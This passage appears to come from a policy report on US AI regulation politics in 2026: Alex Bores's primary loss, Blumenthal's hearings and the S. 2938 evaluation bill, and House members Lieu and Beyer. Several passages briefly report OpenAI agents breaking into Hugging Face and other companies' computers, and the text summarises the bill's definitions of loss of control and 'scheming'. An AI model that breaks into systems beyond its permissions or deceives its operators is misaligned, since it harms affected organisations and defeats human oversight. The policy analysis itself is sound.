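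Lasher easily carried the Upper West Side. He also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, where observers had expected Bores to do well because he represented much of it in the Assembly. Bores did best in areas with younger voters, such as Kips Bay, Midtown and Hudson Yards.

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He then promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, Rogelberg reported.

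### What the polls suggest

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Izaguirre also thought the spending seemed to have helped Bores rather than hurt him, though the polls only partly support these accounts.

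| Poll dates, 2026 | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR, for Conway | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% |
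| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| June 23 | Primary result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% |

The February polls differed so much that each super PAC could claim its ads were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's poll had Bores in first place while Leading the Future's had him 12 points behind. The sponsors chose which polls to release, so comparing polls by the same company is safer.

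GQR found that Bores rose from 11 percent to 26 percent between late winter and May. Over the same period, Lasher rose from 11 percent to 23 percent without comparable attacks on him. Hart found a gain of two points for Bores and six for Lasher. Both experienced politicians were becoming better known, which probably explains most of Bores's rise. The attacks may have added a little by giving reporters a reason to write about him. But the earliest of these polls came after Think Big's first two ads, so none of them measured his support before the ads.

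The evidence that the attacks caused his loss is also weak. A mid-May Emerson poll showed him two points behind Lasher, with 32 percent undecided. By election day, Bores had gained about 15 points and Lasher about 17. Over those weeks, Think Big spent millions more against Bores, and his allies spent even more for him. The gap between the two leading candidates grew only slightly, by an amount well within the poll's margin of error.

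The race was still close enough that the ads could have decided it. Bores's losses on the Upper East Side may have come from the Palantir ad turning some of his own constituents against him, but they could equally have come from older voters' trust in Nadler and Bloomberg. Leading the Future did not claim the result as a victory. Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who favored a national framework, which Calvin took as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss.

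Anthropic-linked money may have hurt Bores by giving Lasher his best line of attack. No published poll measured this, and the close result suggests that the harm was small or that the ads made up for it. There is clearer evidence that the money bought little, since Bores was roughly level with Lasher before most of it arrived and finished four points behind. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion," but it could not because Bores lost.

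The simplest explanation is that voters had little reason to choose based on AI and chose on other grounds, which favored Lasher. He had Nadler's endorsement, support in Nadler's old neighborhood and $10 million from Bloomberg. Establishment support did not guarantee victory in New York that night. Moore (2026) reported in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that challengers on the left beat two sitting House Democrats, Dan Goldman and Adriano Espaillat. But disagreements over Israel mattered in those races, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani had endorsed the challengers. Lasher and Bores held similar views on Israel, and Mamdani stayed out of their race. Without a dispute over Israel, endorsements and neighborhood loyalties probably counted for more.

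### How much voters cared about AI

An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, which Gioino cites, found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats, 72 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans. Bores gave a higher figure, putting support for more regulation at 80 percent.

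However, few people seemed to vote based on AI. It ranked only 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose Research survey, although its importance had grown the most. Kovacevich said he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters. Gioino compared the issue to gun control, which most Americans have favored for decades but Congress has rarely acted on.

The ranking fits the primary fairly well. A voter can favor AI regulation and still choose a candidate for opposing Trump or having a trusted endorsement. When both leading candidates favor regulation, even a voter who cares a lot about AI has to look for smaller differences, such as which candidate knows more or has less troubling donors.

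But the survey was national, and AI was unusually prominent in Manhattan. Strauss reported that Bores had united pro-Israel moderates with progressive groups critical of Israel by stressing that he would be tough on AI companies. Some of his voters probably chose him for his stance on AI companies, though nobody has measured how many.

The primary also took place a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and almost three months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Bores might have done better in October, when the dangers his law addressed were in the news. But Lasher could have pointed to the same events and to his own support for the law.

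### After the loss

On September 15 Bores started a nonprofit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, before the presidential election year. Bores told Gioino that he wanted to bring together the groups Democrats already trust on AI, help them develop their own agendas and find "a shared floor" of policies they all support. The RAISE Act had depended on a coalition of 55 organizations, some interested in AI safety and others in issues such as chatbots in schools.

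Who Decides will work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states. Bores said he wished he had the money to outspend Leading the Future. He thinks the time to shape the debate is limited, because most voters have settled views on Medicare but not on AI. His $10 million is more than Leading the Future spent to defeat him, and he can spend it in many places, not just one Manhattan district.

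Democrats also started asking for Bores's advice after his defeat. He said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Coxon resigned. Those are his own counts, and he did not name the politicians.

### Whether other legislators were deterred

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would discourage state legislators and members of Congress from regulating AI, Fortune reported. The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) page summarizes his June article as saying that the result would show other politicians whether they could challenge the industry. After losing, he argued that the attempt to frighten people had failed. "Instead, they learned just how ready people are to push back," he said in a statement Moore quoted.

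Politicians already committed to regulation continued to support it. Lasher kept his position, and Wiener won his seat while proposing stricter rules than before. On the day Bores lost, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won his race after openly criticizing AI super PACs. Hochul and Newsom both called for stronger rules in the autumn. Axios concluded after the June primaries that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic."

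But most of these politicians had already taken a side. A super PAC that wants to deter legislators is more interested in the undecided ones. A state legislator who quietly drops an idea for a bill leaves no record of it. Even a legislator who thinks Bores gained from the attacks might not want to face $8 million in ads without knowing whether friendly groups would spend $19 million in response. Kovacevich thought another battle on that scale was unlikely.

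The effect of the primary is also hard to isolate because the break-in and the resignation gave politicians new reasons to support regulation within three months of Bores's defeat. Without those events, more legislators might have avoided the subject.

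## Richard Blumenthal's hearings and bills in the Senate

Richard Blumenthal was Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years before he joined the U.S. Senate in 2011, and he often sued companies in that job. In 1996 he sued the tobacco industry to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers, and two years later Connecticut and 45 other states shared a settlement of about $206 billion. He also joined the antitrust case that the federal government and a group of states brought against Microsoft. In 2008 he and Roy Cooper, then North Carolina's attorney general, led almost all the states in reaching an agreement that required the social network Myspace to add protections for children.

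The tobacco lawsuits exposed internal records showing that cigarette makers had known for decades how dangerous smoking was. Blumenthal heard similar evidence about social media in October 2021, when he chaired the Senate hearing at which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, described the company's own research on how Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. He and the Republican Marsha Blackburn then wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year.

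At his first AI hearing, in May 2023, Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the dangers became real. That regret explains his urgency better than his interest in catastrophes. Attorneys general, as Blumenthal once was, usually sue after a product has hurt people, and his early worries about AI were mostly about familiar harms such as fraud and lost jobs. He still writes bills about such harms. His SAFE Bet Act, listed in a legislative tracker from the law firm Steptoe, would limit how sports betting companies use AI to track gamblers and target them with offers. He began to stress weapons and loss of control after scientists and executives testified about them.

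### A safe seat and no laboratory

Blumenthal won his third term in 2022 by about 15 points and does not face voters again until 2028, when he will be 82. The AI super PACs that fought over Alex Bores's 2026 primary therefore had no Blumenthal race to spend on. Connecticut has no frontier AI developer, and its economy relies more on insurance, finance and defense manufacturing, so he could propose strict rules for AI laboratories without threatening a major local employer. By contrast, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, represented parts of Silicon Valley.

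Blumenthal had an advantage over state politicians because companies could not escape a federal law by leaving Connecticut. In 2024 Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto a state bill on AI discrimination because he feared it would deter businesses, and the bill died. Connecticut's lack of an AI laboratory therefore cannot fully explain Blumenthal's support for AI regulation.

His distance from the industry also had a drawback. He lacked Scott Wiener's friends at AI companies and Bores's technical training, so he had to learn about AI risk mostly from his staff and witnesses.

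### The hearing with Sam Altman

In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a former state attorney general like Blumenthal, was its senior Republican. On May 16, six months after the release of ChatGPT, they questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in his first appearance before Congress.

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. ChatGPT had written the words, and software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches. He asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. Later he read an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman had been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called "my biggest nightmare in the long term." Altman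 had been writing about human survival, so the exchange shows that Blumenthal was still far from addressing catastrophic risk.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licenses. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, favored a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM, by contrast, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

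Blumenthal was open to an agency but wary. He warned that Congress could create ten agencies and companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He had regulated large companies himself and had often seen that happen.

### The hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The hearing on July 25 focused much more on catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. He said models at the time could supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably. He thought that, if trends continued, models might supply all of them within two or three years. He recommended securing the supply of advanced chips, requiring tests and audits of new models, and paying for research on measuring dangerous abilities.

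Yoshua Bengio, who later endorsed SB 1047, said he had once expected human-level AI to take many decades, but now thought it could arrive in anywhere from a few years to two decades. He supported licenses for organizations that build powerful systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted regulators to recall systems that broke the rules. He also called for a kill switch that would operate if an AI system replicated itself or broke into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did at another company three years later.

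Blumenthal said at the hearing that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency, and that it should research countermeasures as well as react to problems. More than one witness helped change his mind. Altman had given him the idea of a license in May, and Amodei had given him a concrete reason to act before a model's release, because the usual consumer-protection approach, in which the state sues a careless company, would come too late after a biological attack.

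### The licensing framework

On September 8, 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a federal AI law. Its central proposal was an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The body would also cover models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so the plan also drew on Montgomery's approach.

The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, and wanted to make clear that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what users post, does not protect them. They called for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose their models' training data, limits and accuracy, and give independent researchers access. A public database would list reported incidents.

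The framework did not spell out the licensing procedure, but its conditions imply a sequence. A company planning a model like GPT-4 would first register with the oversight body and describe the model. It would then have to show that it had a program for managing risks, a plan for testing before release, rules for handling data and a way to report incidents. The body could audit the company to check that these were in place. If auditors found that the company had promised to test whether the model could help a novice make a nerve agent but had hired nobody able to run the test, the body could withhold the license until the company fixed the problem.

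After release, the company would have to keep the programs running and report serious incidents. If it stopped testing new versions, it would violate the license's conditions and could lose the license, as Altman had proposed. The framework left open how long a review could take, whether a company could appeal, and whether a model could fail for bad test results even if the company had done all its paperwork. The last omission is important because a license that depends only on a company's procedures would be easier to administer, but the public would learn less about the model from it.

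### Whether licensing protects big companies

Licensing could entrench the companies it regulates. An application takes lawyers, auditors and months of waiting, which could ruin a small competitor but would cost a large company only a small share of its revenue. Large companies also have more staff to help the regulator write the standards. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing made critics suspicious, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, added to their suspicion when he endorsed the framework at another Blumenthal hearing, on September 12.

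Altman had answered this in May by saying that the rules should apply to the most capable systems and leave small startups alone. That works if only the largest companies can reach the threshold, but the framework had no such threshold. It would have covered a small company selling facial recognition software. Within two years many companies had models as capable as GPT-4, so a fixed capability standard would have covered a growing number of smaller companies. The senators proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules to stop the oversight body's staff from favoring companies they might later work for, but those rules would not have lowered the cost of applying.

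Altman's change of position weakens the suspicion somewhat. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He would have had less reason to abandon licensing if it had been a reliable way to protect OpenAI from competitors. But he may simply have no longer needed to offer anything because the government had become friendlier.

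### Whether any agency has the skill

The other main objection was that no agency knew enough to decide which models were safe. Drug regulators can ask for trials with agreed measures of success, but nobody had an agreed test for whether a model might escape control. Without one, a regulator would either approve everything or delay releases out of caution. It would also have to compete for experts with companies that could pay several times a government salary.

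Blumenthal took this seriously, as his remark about companies running circles around an agency shows. The usual reply is that the government gains expertise by doing the work, and that an agency will never exist if it must be fully capable before it is created. The government already had some expertise. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and its nuclear security agency later tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within a few months of the framework. These offices could judge particular dangers well, but licensing every general-purpose model is a much broader job.

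The framework also lacked support from the Senate's leadership. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had begun holding closed meetings on AI with executives, researchers and advocates. His 2024 roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in research spending and did not adopt licensing. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake. Blumenthal's hearings were public, so it is possible to trace where his ideas came from. As a subcommittee chair, however, he could not bring a licensing bill to the floor on his own, and he lost the chairmanship after Republicans won the Senate in November 2024.

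### What S. 2938 would do

Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Blumenthal was the only original cosponsor. Hawley sponsored the bill because his party controlled the Senate, but it continued the work the two had begun when Blumenthal was chairman.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up an evaluation program within 90 days. It covers anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California and New York laws use the same computing threshold, but this bill has no revenue test, so it would cover a laboratory with no customers and might cover a small company that heavily modified a large open model. A company's duties would begin when it took steps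 to start the training run.

The energy secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a resolution that became law. Updating the threshold would therefore be about as hard as passing a new bill.

Developers would have to take part in the program and give the secretary whatever the program needed, such as the system's code, training data and weights, and details of how they trained it. The department would test for loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by adversaries, and "scheming," which the bill defines as a system deceiving the people who design or operate it. Testers would have to use techniques at least as strong as those real attackers use to get around a model's safeguards. Much of the testing would be classified, and the department would use outside assessors and blind tests where feasible.

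Some of these definitions are very broad. A system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" counts as a loss-of-control scenario, which would include a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three. The list of adverse incidents also includes significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which the state laws left out of their definitions of catastrophic risk. The breadth is less of a problem here than it would be in a liability rule, because the definitions affect only what the government studies, but testers with limited time would still have to decide what to look for.

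Under S. 2938, a company that refused to cooperate could not release its model, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights. It would also owe at least $1 million for each day of a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in SB 53, that minimum is 73 percent of a day's revenue. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

### How this differs from a license

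S. 2938 requires developers to cooperate with the tests but not to pass them. If the department found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it would put the finding in a formal report and recommend ways to contain the danger. The developer could still release the model if it had handed over everything the secretary asked for, whereas a licensing body could refuse to allow the release.

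Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market. That is the likely effect, but the bill requires only that a company be participating and have provided what the secretary requested before a release, not that the tests be finished. A secretary could therefore delay a model by repeatedly asking for more, or help a company by asking for very little.

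Because of this discretion, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, even though it gives the department no formal power to regulate. The review also notes that the bill provides no new money. The Energy Department answers the complaint about expertise better than a new agency would have, but it would still need many more testers, and Blumenthal had warned two years earlier about agencies without resources.

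The bill keeps licensing as a possibility. The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would have to include recommended standards, certification and licensing requirements, and ways to monitor the computing power that AI systems use. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to offer options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

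S. 2938 is easier to defend than the framework because it would collect information from companies before Congress decided on permanent rules. Many opponents of SB 1047 had said that nobody knew how to test for catastrophic abilities, and this information would help fill that gap. But while Congress considered the findings, the public would have little protection from a cooperative company with a dangerous model. Collecting the weights of every frontier model in one department would also give spies an attractive target, though the department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

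The bill would have applied only in part to the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's agents did several things the bill lists as loss-of-control behaviors, and OpenAI would have had to open its largest models to government testers. But the release ban would not have applied, because the company was using the models internally, and the bill sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

### The letter of September 2026

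Nothing happened to the bill for a year. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favors light regulation, chaired that committee.

The break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave the sponsors a new opening. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 to demand a vote, arguing that rogue agents had removed any doubt about the threat to the country's computer systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Hawley made a milder case in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying the Trump administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more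 process around it."

Hawley's version was shrewd because it let Republicans support the bill without criticizing the president. But it left unclear why the administration would want a law requiring what it could already do by agreement. The bill would create a legal duty, which a company cannot withdraw from when the results become embarrassing.

### The rival Senate draft

A different bill had a better chance of becoming law that month. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and would involve the federal courts in disputes. Nobody had published a text, so the public knew about the bill only through aides and lobbyists.

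The draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Blumenthal would have known the idea from the Kids Online Safety Act. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

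In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, a difficult trade for the state sponsors. Governors Newsom and Hochul had both removed the power to stop a dangerous release, and the Senate draft would have created that power at the federal level. But a federal official who disliked regulation could leave it unused, and the states would already have lost SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

| | Licensing framework (2023) | S. 2938 (2025) | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (2026) |
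|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Agency | A new independent body | Department of Energy | A role for the commerce secretary; testing role in dispute |
| Developer's main duty | Get and keep a license | Take part in testing and hand over what the secretary requests | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe |
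| Power to stop an unsafe model | Yes, by refusing a license | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Yes, with a challenge in court |
| Penalty | Not specified | At least $1 million a day | Not reported |
| State laws | No override proposed | No override | Override |

S. 2938 looks weaker than the draft on the power to stop a release, but it had a published text and would have left the states free to do more. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which was holding the bill, was not part of the negotiations. She told Roll Call she opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and on the Senate floor she called for independent testing. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, she has also presented her own framework for catastrophic risks. Blumenthal's bill therefore faced a competing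 proposal from a fellow Democrat.

### Trump and Johnson

In a post that Solender quotes, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He argued that strict regulation would bankrupt the industry and that President Xi Jinping would do nothing to slow AI in China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

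He had a point about existing powers, as California showed two months later when it sued OpenAI under old consumer and nuisance laws. But those powers mostly apply after harm has occurred, and a president who considers the danger a hoax is unlikely to use them beforehand.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took a more conventional position. He said that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could "self-police," and that Congress could not impose a moratorium because the United States would lose its lead over China. His argument against a moratorium was a reply to people who wanted to halt AI development, but S. 2938 would have let a company keep training and selling models as long as it let the government test them. Johnson's objection is stronger against the Senate draft, which could have kept an American model off the market while a Chinese one went on sale.

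Johnson also controlled the House calendar, and he signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, which ended after the election. Even if the Senate had passed S. 2938 in September, the House would not have voted on it until mid-November at the earliest.

Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law. Thune kept negotiating. Most of their colleagues felt less urgency, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

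### How the talks stalled

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that by September 11 the Senate negotiators were divided over how far to go. Other senators tried a faster route, unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Kennedy, who had asked Altman for rules in 2023, planned to use it for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterward too.

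One objection is enough to defeat a request for unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, this way around the end of September, though two of his less contentious bills passed. Hawley and Blumenthal had demanded a regular vote, which needs the majority leader's cooperation and usually the support of 60 senators.

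By September 29, the main talks had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. He had himself canceled a committee session before the August recess to concentrate on children's safety.

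### December 2026

S. 2938 expires with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, so Blumenthal and Hawley will have to introduce it again. Because of the election, Democrats will then control the committees in both chambers, and Blumenthal could regain the power to call hearings that he had in 2023.

His main ideas are now common among Democrats. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for bills on independent testing and companies' liability for harm, both part of the 2023 framework. The race for Senate majority leader is now partly a contest over AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee on AI, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). Schumer's stated priorities include protecting consumers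 from data centers' energy costs.

Voters' concern about AI helps S. 2938. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity costs, which the bill does not address. Even so, the result is a large change from the spring, when AI ranked low among voters' concerns.

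Passing AI legislation would still be difficult. John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates for leader in a letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Even then, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, and 11 to override a veto if every senator voted. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, told Reuters, in a report republished by Claims Journal, that legislation was much more likely than people expected. He pointed out that Democrats could attach AI rules to one of the routine bills Congress has to pass each year, which Trump would find harder to veto.

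### What the alliance with Hawley was worth

Hawley was an awkward partner for a Democrat. He led the Senate objections to the 2020 election result, and Blumenthal was one of seven Democrats who filed an ethics complaint against him and Cruz in January 2021. Two years later, Blumenthal and Hawley were running AI hearings together. Both were former state attorneys general who favored suing technology companies. They kept working together on narrower bills, including one in October 2025 to keep AI companion chatbots away from minors.

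Blumenthal's alliance with Hawley gave his proposals a Republican backer at a time when Democrats could not bring anything to the floor. Hawley also did not demand preemption in return. He had opposed the attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, whereas the Thune and Cruz draft and the main bipartisan bill in the House both included an override. Hawley may have been the best Republican partner available to a Democrat who wanted both federal testing and state laws.

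Few other Republicans joined Hawley, who was unusual in his party in wanting to regulate AI companies this strictly. Republicans ran Congress, but the leaders who controlled the calendar had other priorities, and Hawley's bill, S. 2938, never got a committee vote.

It is harder to show that working with Hawley hurt Blumenthal among Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. S. 2938 did not fit neatly into either camp, because it was bipartisan but threatened companies with ruinous fines. Democrats mostly focused on other efforts. Klobuchar represented them in the Senate talks, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited a House colleague's bill as an example of the party's work. Resentment of Hawley could have contributed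 to the lack of attention, but committee assignments explain it at least as well, since the Commerce Committee had the bill and neither sponsor was running the talks there.

The bill's design could also have put off some Democrats. It would have given the weights of every frontier model to a cabinet secretary whom Trump can fire, and kept much of the testing secret. Representative Lori Trahan, promoting her own bill in September, said safety work should take place "out in the open where the public can see it." She did not mention S. 2938, which lacks that openness.

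Hawley probably did not cause the retreat from licensing, because he had signed the 2023 framework too. The government in Washington changed between the two proposals. With Democrats in charge of the Senate, Blumenthal could now look for a partner his colleagues would accept more easily, but he would lose a Republican vote he already has. If Democrats hold 56 seats and all of them support a new version of S. 2938, he and Hawley will need three more Republicans to get it to a final vote.

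## Ted Lieu and Don Beyer in the House

Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both House Democrats, had studied computing, whereas Blumenthal learned about AI mostly from his staff and witnesses.

Lieu came to Ohio from Taiwan as a child and earned degrees in computer science and political science at Stanford. He then served as an Air Force lawyer and spent years in the California legislature before he entered the House in 2015. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote a New York Times essay titled *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out.* He argued that Congress could ignore the AI in a smart toaster but should regulate the AI in a car that can travel at more than 100 miles an hour. He wanted a dedicated AI agency eventually, but thought Congress knew too little to design one. That month he also introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had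 written.

Lieu then introduced two bills that spring with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. The first would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Beyer and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts also sponsored it. The second would have created a 20-member commission to recommend how to regulate AI, with each party choosing half the members.

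Neither bill became law, and Buck left Congress in March 2024. The nuclear bill's failure is more telling, because Pentagon policy already required human control over nuclear launches and no AI company stood to lose anything. In December 2024 Congress did add a statement of policy to the annual defense law that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A later administration can depart from such a statement more easily than from a ban on spending.

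### Beyer's return to school

Beyer ran his family's car dealerships, served two terms as Virginia's lieutenant governor and was ambassador to Switzerland before he entered the House the same year as Lieu. In 2022, in his early seventies, he enrolled at George Mason University to work toward a master's degree focused on machine learning while serving in Congress.

He describes himself as an optimist about AI but takes the risk of extinction seriously. He has said that when people such as Geoffrey Hinton worry about the end of humanity, Congress cannot ignore them, even if the chance is only one in a thousand. That reasoning justifies precautions that impose little burden, such as testing, more readily than burdensome ones. Someone who accepted the one-in-a-thousand figure could still oppose halting AI development if that delayed new medicines for years.

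Beyer's best-known AI bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, is mostly about harms short of catastrophe. He introduced it in December 2023 with Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. It would have told the Federal Trade Commission to decide what developers must disclose about their models' training data, limitations and testing. Copyright owners wanted to know whether companies had trained on their work, and users wanted to know why a model gave biased or false answers.

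The bill covered models, generally those with at least a billion parameters, that had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. Those usage thresholds make sense for copyright and consumer protection, but as a frontier safety bill it would have covered the wrong companies. It could have included a small startup but not a laboratory testing a very powerful model in secret, even though the models that most worry Hinton may be dangerous before they have any customers.

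### The two districts

Lieu represents the coast of Los Angeles County, including Santa Monica and the South Bay. Snap, which makes Snapchat, is based there, and many residents work in film and television. Around El Segundo, aerospace contractors build satellites and weapons near the Space Force command that buys them. No leading AI developer is based in the district, so it has more customers and suppliers of AI companies than companies that regulation might target.

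Beyer's district, across the Potomac from Washington, has centered on Arlington and Alexandria. It contains the Pentagon, the headquarters of Boeing and RTX, and Amazon's second headquarters. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells computing power to many AI companies. Loudoun County, to the west, has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and many of Beyer's constituents share an electric utility with those data centers. In 2024 he co-sponsored a bill to study AI's environmental effects.

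Both men won more than two-thirds of the vote in 2022 and 2024. Their districts gave them reasons to care about military AI and electricity prices. Their technical interests better explain why they also took up AI extinction risk and loss of control, which neither district obviously required.

### The 2024 task force

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up a House task force on AI with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in AI and owns a video game company, chaired it, and Lieu was co-chair. Beyer, Eshoo and Ami Bera were also members. Eshoo and Bera both signed the letter against Scott Wiener's SB 1047 that August.

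The task force published its report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Its 15 chapters covered subjects from farming to intellectual property, but none was devoted to catastrophic risk. The task force favored having existing agencies regulate AI within their own industries, and found little evidence for restricting open models. It described preemption of state laws as having benefits and drawbacks, but did not recommend it.

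A group with equal numbers from each party can publish only what most members of both parties will sign, which favors research, training and standards over requirements that companies oppose. The task force gave its members a common vocabulary and some trust in one another, but it postponed the hardest questions, such as whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer went on to write or support important AI bills.

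### The AI Kill Switch Act

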